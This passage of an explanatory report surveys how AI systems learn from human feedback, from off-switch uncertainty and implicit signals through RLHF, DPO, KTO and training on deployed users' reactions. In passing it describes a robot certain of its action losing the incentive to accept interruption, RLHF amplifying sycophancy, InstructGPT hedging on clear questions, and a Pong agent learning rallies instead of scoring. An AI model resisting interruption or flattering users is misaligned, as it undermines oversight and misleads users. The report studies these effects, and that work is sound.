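E is the average over the robot's uncertainty. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the person might stop an action it would otherwise take, or allow one it would otherwise abandon. The robot benefits from the off switch because the person knows something it doesn't.

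The benefit shrinks when people make mistakes. If the person in the example presses the wrong button with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so at an error rate of 40% it is no better than acting at once. The benefit also disappears if the robot is certain, even mistakenly, that the action is good. A developer who wants a robot to accept interruption therefore has to keep it uncertain about whether its actions are good. Even in the ideal case, pressing the switch only prevents a loss, and the robot still has to find something better to do.

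### Faces, brain signals and mouse movements

People also react to machines without intending to teach them. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed the faces of 17 people, mostly computer science students, as they watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on these earnings, so they had a reason to care. The researchers told viewers they were recording reactions for research, but never asked them to react or to teach.

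The researchers had set the rewards, so they knew which events were good and which were bad. They used these labels to train a neural network to predict the type of event from facial movements and head motion. The network's input included nothing about the taxi, so the researchers could try it on other tasks. To infer a viewer's preferences from the network's predictions, they compared the six possible orderings of passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, and picked the one that best fitted the viewer's reactions.

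The timing of facial reactions made them hard to match to events. People who press a key to give feedback typically respond within 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, but the facial reactions tended to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Viewers could see the taxi heading for a parked car and wince early. If the taxi hit a roadblock and picked up a passenger within a few seconds, a frown could be a reaction to either event. The researchers gave the network a stretch of video for each event and searched for the length and starting point that worked best.

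The faces were also hard to read. Smiles were common but didn't track whether events were good or bad, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval. Reactions to losing 1 dollar and losing 5 looked much alike, so it was hard to tell from a grimace how bad an event was. Six of the researchers tried the ranking task themselves with the objects disguised. Five did better than chance on average, but only one by a statistically convincing margin.

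The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on episodes held out from training. In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi updated its estimates from their faces as it drove, and in nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a taxi moving at random. Cui and colleagues also applied the network to a robot sorting cans from other objects. The network's ranking of eight movements, averaged over viewers, agreed fairly well with the true ranking. However, random movement is an easy baseline to beat, and the viewers sat in an isolated room with nothing else to react to, whereas a user at home might be frowning at something unrelated, such as an email.

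Researchers have also tried to detect objections from brain activity. When a person notices an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a program to estimate the probability, p, that a recording contained this response. They gave a simulated robot arm a reward of 1 − p, combined with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

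In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of its test runs. An arm trained with only the ordinary rewards and penalties never succeeded, while one given extra hand-designed rewards for staying near a good path succeeded in 54%. Results varied widely between runs. The program identified error responses with roughly 70% to 90% accuracy for most people, so the arm could evidently learn from an unreliable signal.

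However, Kim and colleagues replayed brain signals from an older experiment in which 12 people had watched a different robot. Their result supports the claim that a robot can learn from noisy error signals, but it doesn't show that people watching this arm would have produced those signals when it made mistakes. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes the same experiment, so it adds no independent evidence.

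Mouse movements are easier for a developer to collect. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 online workers as they questioned language models. In most of the comparisons, the workers saw two replies side by side and said which they preferred. A model given only the text predicted these preferences with about 55% accuracy, barely better than a coin toss. Adding mouse and eye data raised accuracy to 64%. With mouse data alone it was 63%, and with eye data alone 61%.

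Workers tended to spend longer on the replies they preferred and to read further into them. Mouse data was most useful for long replies, probably because people had to move the mouse to scroll through them. The researchers then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences and had another model grade the results out of 10. Predictions from text alone improved the grades by 0.12 points, and predictions that also used mouse data improved them by 0.35. This is a useful gain, but a predictor with 64% accuracy is still wrong about more than a third of individual comparisons. The method also depended on workers having two replies to choose between, because time spent on one reply means much less without a second to compare it with.

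### Skipping and leaving

If people read further into replies they like, skipping the rest of a reply is some evidence that the user disliked it. The evidence is weak, because she may also have stopped reading when the first line answered her question. To tell the difference, the developer needs to know what she did next, such as whether she asked the same question again or got on with her work.

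Avoidance can also depend on timing. In an interview published by Robohub, a researcher gives the example of a person who takes an object from a robot and sets it aside. This implies that it was the wrong object to hand over at that moment, though the person may need it five minutes later. A robot that learned never to offer the object would be overgeneralizing. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) proposes combining such non-verbal clues with explicit feedback, which could help clarify their meaning.

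Leaving altogether is probably the strongest form of avoidance, and unlike the other reactions, it ends the data from that person. Someone who punishes or stops a robot will usually be there for its next attempt, so her next reaction can show whether it has improved. If she leaves, the developer can't test a remedy on her, and the people who remain are increasingly those who didn't mind what made her leave.

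Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users and 300 of them dislike its closing offers. Each week, 10% of the users who dislike the offers leave, compared with 2% of everyone else, and 5% of the remaining users who dislike them complain. In the first week the developer gets 15 complaints, or 1.5 for every 100 users. After 20 weeks, only about 36 of the 300 remain, along with 467 of the other 700, and complaints have fallen to about two a week, or fewer than 0.4 for every 100 users. The complaint rate has dropped by about three quarters because most of the users who disliked the offers have left, though the developer could mistake this for an improvement in the assistant.

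If the developer retrains the assistant on the remaining users' reactions, the error can get worse. The new version will suit the people who tolerated the old one, and the developer will have even less evidence about what the others wanted. One remedy is to give randomly chosen users a version without the offers from the start and compare how many people leave each version. The comparison shows which version keeps more people, even if the developer never learns why any particular person left.

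Experiments on feedback lose people in the same way. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) reports two studies of how people train a virtual dog. Only 97 of the 169 users finished training at least one dog, and the researchers analysed only finished sessions, so those who gave up in frustration don't appear in the results. Chang and colleagues required workers to spend at least 90 seconds with the language models, and screened them partly by how much of the replies they viewed. This was a sensible way to exclude people who only wanted the money, but it also makes the data less informative about users who would normally skim a reply and leave.

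### Silence

TAMER ignores silence, because the trainer may be distracted or already satisfied. Most of the Tetris trainers went quiet when they thought the program couldn't get any better, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting silence. COACH also leaves the policy unchanged when the trainer does nothing. Another approach is to record silence as a score of zero, but then the system needs a rule for whether zero counts as good, because it is higher than a punishment, or bad, because it is lower than praise.

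Loftin and colleagues showed that the answer depends on the trainer. Some people praise correct actions and say nothing about wrong ones, so their silence means "wrong". Others punish wrong actions and say nothing about correct ones, so theirs means "right". The researchers describe each trainer with two numbers, μ⁺ and μ⁻ (mu), which are the probabilities that she stays silent after an action she considers correct or incorrect. If she misjudges an action with probability ε (epsilon), the chances of silence are:

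P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Suppose a dog trainer misjudges one move in five, and stays silent after 10% of the moves she considers correct and 90% of those she considers wrong. She will then be silent after 26% of correct moves and 74% of incorrect ones. If the dog has four equally likely directions, her silence lowers the probability that it chose correctly from 25% to about 10%. With a trainer who has the opposite habit, silence raises that probability to about 49%. If a trainer is equally likely to stay silent whether she considers a move correct or wrong, her silence carries no information about the move.

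The system usually starts without information about a trainer's habits, but it can infer them. Once explicit praise and punishment have established the correct move in some situations, the system can calculate how often she stayed silent there after correct moves and after incorrect ones. It can then use these rates to interpret her silence in other situations.

To test the idea, the researchers asked people to train a virtual dog to run towards rats, which appeared at any of 12 points around a field. In a study with many experienced dog trainers, a version of the dog that assumed people would comment on nearly everything learned the task perfectly in 23% of sessions, compared with 50% for a version that inferred each trainer's habits. The trainers often rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones, so the first version missed much of the information in their silence.

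Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Something from Nothing*, classified 227 training sessions by how people gave feedback. In 125 sessions, people usually praised correct moves but stayed silent after most wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, in six they mainly punished, and in three they rarely praised or punished. Silence was therefore much more likely to mean disapproval than approval.

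These proportions don't apply to everyone. The researchers had recruited partly from dog-training communities, where many people favour rewards over punishment. In a later study, they paid online workers to train a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, with a bonus if it learned well. In about 86% of those sessions, the workers usually responded to both correct and incorrect moves. Habits can also change partway through a session, as they did in about 15% of sessions in the first study. Ordinary users of a chat assistant haven't agreed to train it, as the participants in both studies had, so their silence may just mean they have other things to do.

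### Reports of side effects

A report of harm can be enough to improve a system that already does its job well. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) studies such systems when they cause harm that their designers didn't foresee. For example, a robot may push a box to the right place but dirty a rug on the way. After deployment, the robot learns a penalty for such side effects from people's approval, corrections or demonstrations, or from its own exploration.

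The robot then treats the task as its first priority and the side effects as its second. The designer sets a slack, the amount of task performance the robot may give up to avoid harm. Suppose the route across the rug scores 100 on the original task, and a route around it scores 92. With a slack of 10, the robot goes around. With a slack of 5, it keeps crossing the rug however many people object, unless it finds a detour that scores at least 95.

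This robot can choose a route without being told which one to take, because it uses the reports to learn what to avoid and the original task to rank the remaining routes. A developer could handle the closing offers similarly by treating a good answer as the main task and the offer as a side effect. The assistant would then look for a reply that answers the question almost as well without an offer. This wouldn't work for a user who objects to the answer itself, because the assistant would choose a replacement using the same standard the user is complaining about.

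Saisubramanian and colleagues found in simulations that their method could reduce side effects, but that the form of feedback biased what the robot learned to avoid. The robot also needs a rule for situations that nobody has reported. It will repeat any harm that people haven't noticed if it treats these situations as safe, but it may take long detours around harmless things if it treats them as dangerous. People are also less likely to report harm to somebody else, so the owner of the rug may learn of the problem before anyone reports it to the robot.

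## How does RLHF rest on the same inference?

RLHF applies the two-option choice formula to raters' choices between replies. The developer then trains the assistant to give more of the replies that raters seem to want. This training can make the assistant almost always give the kind of reply that a modest majority of raters preferred.

### Collecting comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. The systems learning these tasks needed far too much practice for a person to judge all of it, so a reward model scored it instead. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal or say they couldn't compare them. Each comparison typically took three to five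 seconds.

With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on eight robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons on each of seven Atari games, it did as well as or better than ordinary training on some, but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, using 900 comparisons that took them less than an hour. People judged under 1% of the systems' interactions.

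The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only about early, clumsy behaviour. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. Developers of chat assistants therefore try to collect comparisons of replies from the model they are training or a closely related one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh feedback.

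OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the method to general requests in 2022. The company started from GPT-3, a language model that continued text but often ignored instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good replies to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests and produced the starting model.
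2. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 requests. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons.
3. The model practised on about 31,000 further requests, with the reward model scoring its replies.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. On tasks where the reply should use only information in the request, such as summaries, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most of the contractors who judged the models had also supplied the training data, which could have inflated the results. But contractors who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model had learned more than the tastes of the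 people who supplied its data.

### Turning comparisons into scores

The reward model gives a score r(x, y) to a reply y to a request x. The Bradley-Terry model, with the reliability β set to 1, links the scores to the raters' choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

This is a shorter way to write the two-option formula, where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Fixing β does not restrict the model, because rescaling the scores has the same effect as changing β.

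Developers fit the network by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores predict the recorded choices:

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here y_w is the reply the rater preferred, y_l is the one she rejected, E is the average over all comparisons and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is large when the network scores the rejected reply well above the preferred one. Minimizing it finds the scores that make the raters' choices most likely.

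Suppose 100 raters compare replies A and B, and 73 prefer A. The loss is smallest when σ(gap) is 0.73, which gives a gap of log(73/27), or about 1. The comparisons determine only this gap. Scores of 1 and 0 fit as well as scores of 101 and 100, so the fit can't show whether either reply is good. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred reply is often only better than the alternative, not correct.

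The gap between scores also doesn't measure how strongly raters felt. Some developers let raters say how much better one reply is, on a scale of five or eight points, but according to Lambert they usually reduce the answer to a simple choice before training. The gap then depends only on how often raters agree. If 73 raters slightly prefer A and 27 strongly dislike it, A's fitted score is still higher by 1.

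The estimated gap also depends on how the developer expects raters to err. Under the plain formula, raters almost never pick the worse reply when the gap is very large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the options. Under that assumption, the same 73 votes for A give a gap of about 1.13, because some of the 27 votes for B, and a few of those for A, would be random.

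A developer rarely has 100 judgements of one pair. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most comparisons, to save money. The network therefore has to estimate the gap from choices between other, similar replies. Ouyang and colleagues' network correctly predicted about 72% of choices by contractors whose judgements it had trained on and about 70% of choices by other contractors. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

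The reward model's scores can reflect anything that helps predict the raters' choices, including the instructions the raters were given. InstructGPT tended to hedge, even when a question had a clear answer. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

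### Training the model against the scores

The developer now trains the policy π, the model that writes the replies, to maximize:

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the model's replies. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π_ref. The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. Most papers call it β, but it is a different quantity from the reliability β of a person's choices. The drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

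KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

The penalty is averaged over the trained model's own replies. It is zero if the trained model and the starting model give every reply with the same probability, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on replies that the starting model rarely gave. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those that raters compared. Without the penalty, training could also lead the model to repeat one high-scoring reply or write ungrammatical text that happens to score well.

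The best possible policy under this objective is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

The starting model supplies the initial probabilities, and training multiplies each by a factor that rises exponentially with the reply's score. Dividing by Z(x) makes the results add up to one. Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible reply. Developers instead approach the best policy gradually: they have the model write replies, score them and make the high-scoring ones more likely.

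### How training amplifies a majority

Suppose A and B are the only two replies, the starting model gives each one half the time, and λ is 0.5. Reply A scores 1 and B scores 0, as in the vote of 73 to 27. The table shows the value of the developer's objective for different shares of A.

| Share of A | Average score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
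| 88% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The total is highest when the model gives A 88% of the time, although only 73% of the raters preferred A. The best policy has the same form as the formula for a person's choices, but with a reliability of 1/λ. Here that is 2, compared with 1 for the raters, so the trained model favours A more consistently than they did. If λ were 1, it would reproduce their proportions.

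Real penalties are usually much weaker. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the best policy in the example gives A more than 99.99% of the time. The minority's preference almost disappears from the policy's answers, even though the reward model recorded the minority's size correctly.

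The starting model can offset this effect. If it gives B ten times as often as A, and λ is 0.5, the best policy gives A only 42% of the time, although most raters prefer A. Real training may also stop before it reaches the best policy, so the formula is a better guide to the direction in which training pushes a model than to a particular assistant's behaviour.

Whether amplification is harmful depends on why the raters disagreed. If A is correct and 27 raters misread it, the assistant should give A every time, and training has usefully removed their mistakes. If the 27 raters have different tastes, an assistant that always gives A serves them badly. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, people have no strong preference between two synonyms, but a trained model may use one nearly all the time.

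In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the best policy reproduces the proportions implied by the reward model. In tests on two small language models, this reduced the mismatch with those proportions by 29% and 41%. Slocum and colleagues instead let the developer adjust variety separately from closeness to the starting model, and got the best results with a compromise between standard training and proportional representation. They suggest that matching the proportions exactly may preserve some of the raters' random errors along with their real differences.

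Training can also amplify traits that nobody intended to reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if an undesirable trait is unusually common among high-scoring replies, stronger training makes it more common in the assistant.

### Teaching a model what to avoid

To teach a model to avoid harm, developers need comparisons in which at least one reply might be harmful. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic collected them. In one task, workers chose the more helpful of two replies. In another, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and chose the less harmful of two. The researchers trained some models on the helpfulness choices alone and others on both kinds of choices. The models trained on both were significantly less harmful.

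Suppose a worker asks how to break into a neighbour's house. One reply gives instructions, and the other refuses and suggests calling a locksmith if the worker is locked out. If the worker chooses the refusal, the reward model learns to score it above the instructions. The reward model can then give low scores to instructions for similar crimes that no worker asked about, and training on those scores makes the language model less likely to write them. Unlike a thumbs-down, the choice also teaches the language model what to do instead.

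The model still learns only which reply is preferred to the other, though. If both replies contain instructions, the worker can only choose the less dangerous set, and training then makes that set more likely relative to the other. Training also makes harmful replies less likely without ruling them out. If 95 of 100 workers prefer the refusal, the two replies start equally likely and λ is 0.5, the best policy still gives the instructions about 0.3% of the time. A smaller λ would reduce this rate, but it would also amplify every other majority preference in the data.

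What a model learns to avoid depends on what the developer asks raters to judge. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request could be harmful, so InstructGPT followed most instructions, including harmful ones. When asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. In the final tests, contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the researchers partly tested the model against a standard they had not used to train it.

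### Training on pairs without a reward model

Developers can skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula for the best policy to express a reply's score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = λ · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ · log Z(x)

According to this equation, a reply's score depends on how much more likely the best policy makes it than the starting model did. The term with Z(x) can't be calculated, but it is the same for both replies to a request and disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. The researchers could therefore put the policy directly into the Bradley-Terry loss:

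L(π) = −E[log σ(λ · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − λ · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

This method is called direct preference optimization, or DPO. Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger change when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. In the worked example, DPO has the same optimum as before, with A at 88%, so it amplifies majorities in the same way.

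Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF in tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is also simpler, because the model doesn't have to write new replies during training. But relying on recorded replies is a disadvantage when they no longer resemble what the model writes, as happened with the Pong player's early clips. Xiao and colleagues cite several later studies in which DPO did worse than training with a reward model.

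### Training on single labels

DPO needs two replies to the same request, but a thumbs-down applies to only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from labels that mark a single reply as desirable or undesirable. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly.

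KTO measures how far training has shifted the probability of a reply, using s = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It compares this shift with a reference point z₀, the average drift of the model as a whole. The value of a labelled reply is then:

v = w_D · σ(λ(s − z₀)) if the reply is desirable

v = w_U · σ(λ(z₀ − s)) if the reply is undesirable

Training maximizes the average value, and the weights w_D and w_U set how much desirable and undesirable labels count. For an undesirable reply, the value rises as the model becomes less likely to give it. The reference point z₀ discourages indiscriminate changes, because if the model makes a desirable reply more likely only by shifting its behavior in general, z₀ rises too and the value increases little.

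A punishment is hard to interpret without knowing what the person expected instead. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a reply against everything the model might have said, much as COACH treats a trainer's feedback as a comparison with the system's current behaviour. This assumption is reasonable for someone who knows the assistant well, but a user might instead give a thumbs-down because another company's assistant did better.

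In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed DPO. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones, and compensated by giving each desirable example about 13 times the weight of an undesirable one. KTO still outperformed DPO. This is encouraging for developers whose users complain more often than they praise, but it doesn't show that a model can learn from complaints alone, because the experiment still included some desirable examples.

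Most of the labels also came from comparisons. The researchers marked every preferred reply as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, which they admit is naive. Some rejected replies may have been good. In another test, they kept only one reply per request, so the model never saw a pair, and KTO again beat DPO with 72% less data. These labels still came from an orderly dataset rather than from users, who might press a button out of irritation.

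KTO largely ignores examples that conflict strongly with what the model has learned. This helps if someone pressed the wrong button, but the model may also fail to learn from an unusual complaint that is correct. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

### Adding other sources of reward

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as comparing a math answer with a known solution. Rubric rewards come from another language model, which grades the reply against a list of criteria.

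Developers can combine these sources by using each where it works best or by adding them into one score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that a mixture of verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions outperformed either alone. *QUBRIC* (2026) adds two parts:

R(x, y) = a · G(x, y) + b · S(x, y)

G is the weighted share of general criteria, such as safety, factuality and formatting, that the reply meets. S is the same for criteria specific to the request. The numbers a and b set the balance between G and S.

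A rubric can also list what to avoid. *G3PO* (2026), which combines preferences and verifiable rewards in one training method, tested its models on medical questions with rubrics that included "pitfalls", which lower the score. The combined method scored 48.1%, compared with 45.4% for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The gain is modest, and another language model did the grading. *RUBAS* (2026) applies rubric rewards to the safety of agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions.

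With a rubric, somebody states the reward directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred from choices. But before adding a criterion such as "does not end with an unrequested offer", a developer would need to know that users dislike these offers and how much this matters compared with the other criteria. Comparisons remain useful for qualities that people recognize but can't easily describe. It is hard to say how much the latest assistants depend on comparisons because, as Lambert notes, the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in those models is unknown.

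### What changes when people are asked

RLHF keeps the central assumption of Jeon and colleagues, that people's imperfect choices are evidence about a reward function. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert finds it odd that practitioners rarely draw on inverse reinforcement learning, given how close it is to RLHF.

Asking for a judgement removes some of the worst difficulties in interpreting spontaneous reactions. The developer knows the choice set and doesn't have to guess the grounding. A paid rater also answers nearly every question, and choosing either reply takes her about the same effort.

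On the other hand, the rater doesn't live with the result. If she prefers a reply with bad travel advice, only the user who follows it misses a train. The rater usually didn't write the request either. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to infer what the user had wanted without seeing the context of the request. A rater comparing two replies might also like a closing offer of more help that would annoy her by the tenth conversation. Her choice is therefore only indirect evidence of what a user would want.

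### Whose preferences do raters express?

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters might have. The first is extension, where raters apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. The second is evidence, where raters help the designers find out something independent of the designers' views. This may be a fact, such as whether a medical dose is correct, or what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a joke offensive. The third is authority, where raters help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, much as legislators do.

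The rater's role determines how to interpret a disagreement. Suppose a rater prefers B when the designers prefer A. Under extension, she has made a mistake and the designers can overrule her. Under evidence, the designers may be the ones who are wrong. Under authority, her vote counts whether or not anyone thinks it is correct. Coyne concludes that designers who want extension should recruit people who agree with them, while those who want authority need a representative sample and must not remove people for disagreeing.

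Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because the researchers wrote the instructions, answered contractors' questions and favoured applicants who agreed with them. This fits much of the design, but Ouyang and colleagues say the model also reflects the preferences of the contractors and of the customers who wrote the requests. Coyne classifies the work of Bai and colleagues as evidence because they mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The DPO and KTO papers fit any of the three roles, since they take the preference data as given.

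RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry loss to find the scores that best explain raters' choices. This inference makes sense only if the choices depend on what the developer wants to learn, and so are evidence of it. Extension can meet this requirement if the aim is to learn the designers' preferences and the raters predict them well. Authority may not, because a vote doesn't have to be an estimate of anything. A developer could still use the formula to count votes, but would need a separate argument for letting 73% of the voters determine 88% or 99.99% of the replies.

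Raters' choices can be evidence of what is correct or of what people prefer. When raters judge whether a dose is correct, the minority's votes are probably mistakes, so it makes sense to amplify the majority. But if the aim is to learn what a community prefers, the split between 73 and 27 is part of the answer, and amplification misrepresents it. Coyne therefore recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, instead of asking raters for one overall judgement.

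Coyne would leave matters of style mostly to the designers, though raters may know more about customers' tastes. An assistant's closing offers are a matter of style, so the company may be entitled to decide whether to keep them. But contractors who have learned to judge as the company would are a poor source of evidence about whether users like these offers.

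## How are users' reactions used to train deployed assistants?

If contractors are a poor guide to what users like, a developer can train on users' own reactions. These are plentiful, and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, handles over 400 million autocomplete requests a day. But users' reactions are rarely comparisons, because a user normally sees one reply and then clicks, types, edits or leaves.

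### Which signals developers collect

Feedback buttons are the easiest signal to interpret, but few people press them. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1% to 3%, and notes that these users often hold extreme opinions. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold on a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of replies receive one.

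Follow-up messages are far more common because people write them for their own purposes. A user who needs a better answer will rephrase the question, point out the mistake or ask for what was missing. In a code editor, users also accept or ignore suggestions, and later keep, change or undo the code.

Abandonment is harder to use as a training signal. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals, such as whether someone still uses the chatbot weeks later, are difficult to predict from particular replies, so they used these signals to choose between feedback buttons instead. New users whose share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may both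 press hearts and stay.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends using people's actions over their words as feedback, because people may say things just to be polite. A customer who has given up on a shopping assistant may still thank it, but she won't buy anything. Actions can also reveal faults that users couldn't see during the conversation, for example when a customer returns an item a week later.

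Developers can label a reply with a user's reaction for training, train a reward model on many reactions, or train the assistant directly on text that the user wrote or kept. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal for ChatGPT.

### How often people give feedback while chatting

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback that nobody had requested. One of them read 300 conversations from a public collection of chats with 25 language models. After the researchers removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained feedback. They sorted the 101 cases into five categories:

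| Category | What the user does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Asks for the same thing again | 37 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the reply should have included | 24 |
| Make aware with correction | Points out the error and how to fix it | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Points out the error only | 13 |
| Positive feedback | Confirms or thanks | 9 |

The researchers treat the first four categories as negative. They suggest that praise is rare because correcting an assistant helps the user get what she wants, while thanking it doesn't.

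To collect more examples, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search the rest of the collection. In the conversations they had already read, the model flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the 101 human annotations. It therefore missed 43 real cases, and most of what it flagged was not feedback by the researchers' standard. The model found 173,859 examples across the whole collection. If its accuracy was the same there, only about 75,000 of them would match a human annotator's judgement.

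Some of the apparent mistakes are debatable. One user asked a model how it worked, received a general description, and then asked whether he could build it on his own computer. The program classified this as a request for clarification, but the human annotator thought it was a new question.

The amount of feedback found depends heavily on such decisions. Two papers used language models to classify messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified 27% of all user messages, or about 36% of those that follow a reply, as renewed attempts with feedback. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 17% of follow-ups as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. Much of the gap is probably because the first paper's category includes messages that merely refine a request.

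The groups disagree on whether some reactions are good or bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat a request for clarification as mildly negative, while Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as positive because it is a sign of engagement. If a user reads an explanation of mortgages and asks how the interest works, the first scheme might lower the explanation's score and the second would raise it.

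Long conversations are also ambiguous. Jin and colleagues found that after the fifth turn, 83% of user messages tried a request again and gave feedback. A developer who treated long conversations as a sign of enjoyment would often reward replies that users were still trying to fix.

Even roughly extracted feedback can be useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on 8,448 replies that users had apparently liked, and a human judge preferred their replies to those of the original models 69% to 82% of the time. But the original models had no chat training, so some of the improvement may come from learning what a chat reply looks like.

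### Using complaints as labels

To use a complaint in DPO, a developer also needs a better reply. Wang and colleagues' method, DRIFT, gets one from the model that is being trained. The steps are:

1. Find a reply that a user complained about, and use it as the rejected reply.
2. Show the current model the conversation, including the complaint, and ask it for an improved reply.
3. Use the new reply as the preferred one and train on the pair with DPO.
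4. Repeat with the updated model, keeping the old rejected replies but writing new preferred ones.

The data came from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat in which GPT-4 had labelled users' satisfaction. Users expressed dissatisfaction in about 12% of the conversations and satisfaction in 5%. Before using DRIFT, the researchers trained each model on 491 cases in which a user had complained about a reply and then been happy with a revised one.

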